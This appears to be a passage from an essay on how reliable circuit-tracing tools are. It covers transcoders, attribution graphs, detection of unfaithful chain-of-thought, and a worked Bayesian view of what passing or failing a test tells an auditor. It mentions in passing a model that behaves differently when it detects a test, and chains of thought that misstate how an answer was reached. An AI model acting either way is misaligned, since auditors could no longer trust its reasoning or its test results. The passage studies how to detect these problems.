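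A classifier like this can work even if the graphs are wrong about the mechanism. For example, if a lookup-table transcoder activated more features on unusual inputs, and Llama made more mistakes on those inputs, the number of active features would help predict mistakes. Faithfulness matters more when someone uses a graph to explain an error, as Zhao and colleagues did for the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Llama correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the second 7. The graph contained a strongly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, Llama did the addition first and reached the right answer, 147.

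This is good evidence that the feature mattered in that case. But Zhao and colleagues replaced Llama's MLP layers with transcoders before analysing it, and an auditor would need to know about the original model. They describe the result as a proof of concept and think the method requires too much computation to be a practical checker.

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on the graphs. They want to know whether a chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer, which Claude's account of carrying the 1 did not. To save computation, they trace only a few informative words in each sentence. A neural network compresses each sentence's graph into a list of numbers. They compare the resulting sequence with one built from the model's activations on the written reasoning, and treat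 a large mismatch as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful. They report better results than earlier methods on four datasets.

This method checks a chain of thought against the graph, which it treats as a record of what the model did. If the transcoders took a shortcut that the model didn't, the graph would be wrong, and a faithful chain of thought could look unfaithful. A misleading chain of thought could also pass if the transcoders happened to match it while the model did something else. Good average results on labelled examples reduce this concern, but they cannot show whether the graph or the chain of thought is wrong when the two disagree in a new case.

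Both methods are research prototypes, not audits that a laboratory used to decide whether to release a model. Such an audit would often have to rule something out, for example that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Attribution graphs are harder to use for this purpose because each graph covers one prompt and leaves out inactive features.

### What a pass and a failure would license

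How much a result should change an auditor's mind depends on how often a reliable method would fail the test anyway. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that circuit tracing is reliable and that it isn't. The pass rates here are invented for illustration:

| Assumed pass rates | Belief that the method is reliable after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable method 90%, unreliable method 60% | 60% | 20% |
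| Reliable method 70%, unreliable method 60% | 54% | 43% |

In the first row, a failure says much more than a pass. In the second, the toy is so unusual that neither result says much. Defenders of arithmetic testbeds in effect believe something like the first row, and critics something like the second. Controls can move the test towards the first row by identifying failures that come from the toy or from a known limit of the method:

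| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The network's own neurons score badly too | The network or the scoring is unsuitable, and the result says nothing about transcoders |
| The transcoder fails at low L0 but succeeds with more active features | Sparsity was too strict for a dense computation, which could also affect sums in Llama |
| Features single out particular pairs, but Jacobian matching removes them | The training loss rewarded memorising, which is a concern for text that a language model sees often |
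| The features are right, but the graph omits multiplication in the attention heads | This is the known cost of freezing attention |
| The transcoder fails and none of these explanations fits | Auditors should not rely on a graph's account of an MLP layer without independent evidence |

Even the last result would not overturn findings that researchers have confirmed by intervening on the original model, such as the role of the Texas features in Claude. It would give reason to doubt claims that rest on the graph alone, especially claims about how a layer computes its output.

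Passing the toy-model test would show that sparsity does not have to turn a Fourier computation into a lookup table, at least in one layer and at the settings that worked. It would justify trying the same settings on Llama's addition, where researchers know part of the mechanism. It would not show that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) keep intermediate steps, that transcoders can separate features in superposition, or that graphs capture rare behaviour. An auditor who used a graph to make a claim about a language model would still have to test that claim on the model itself.
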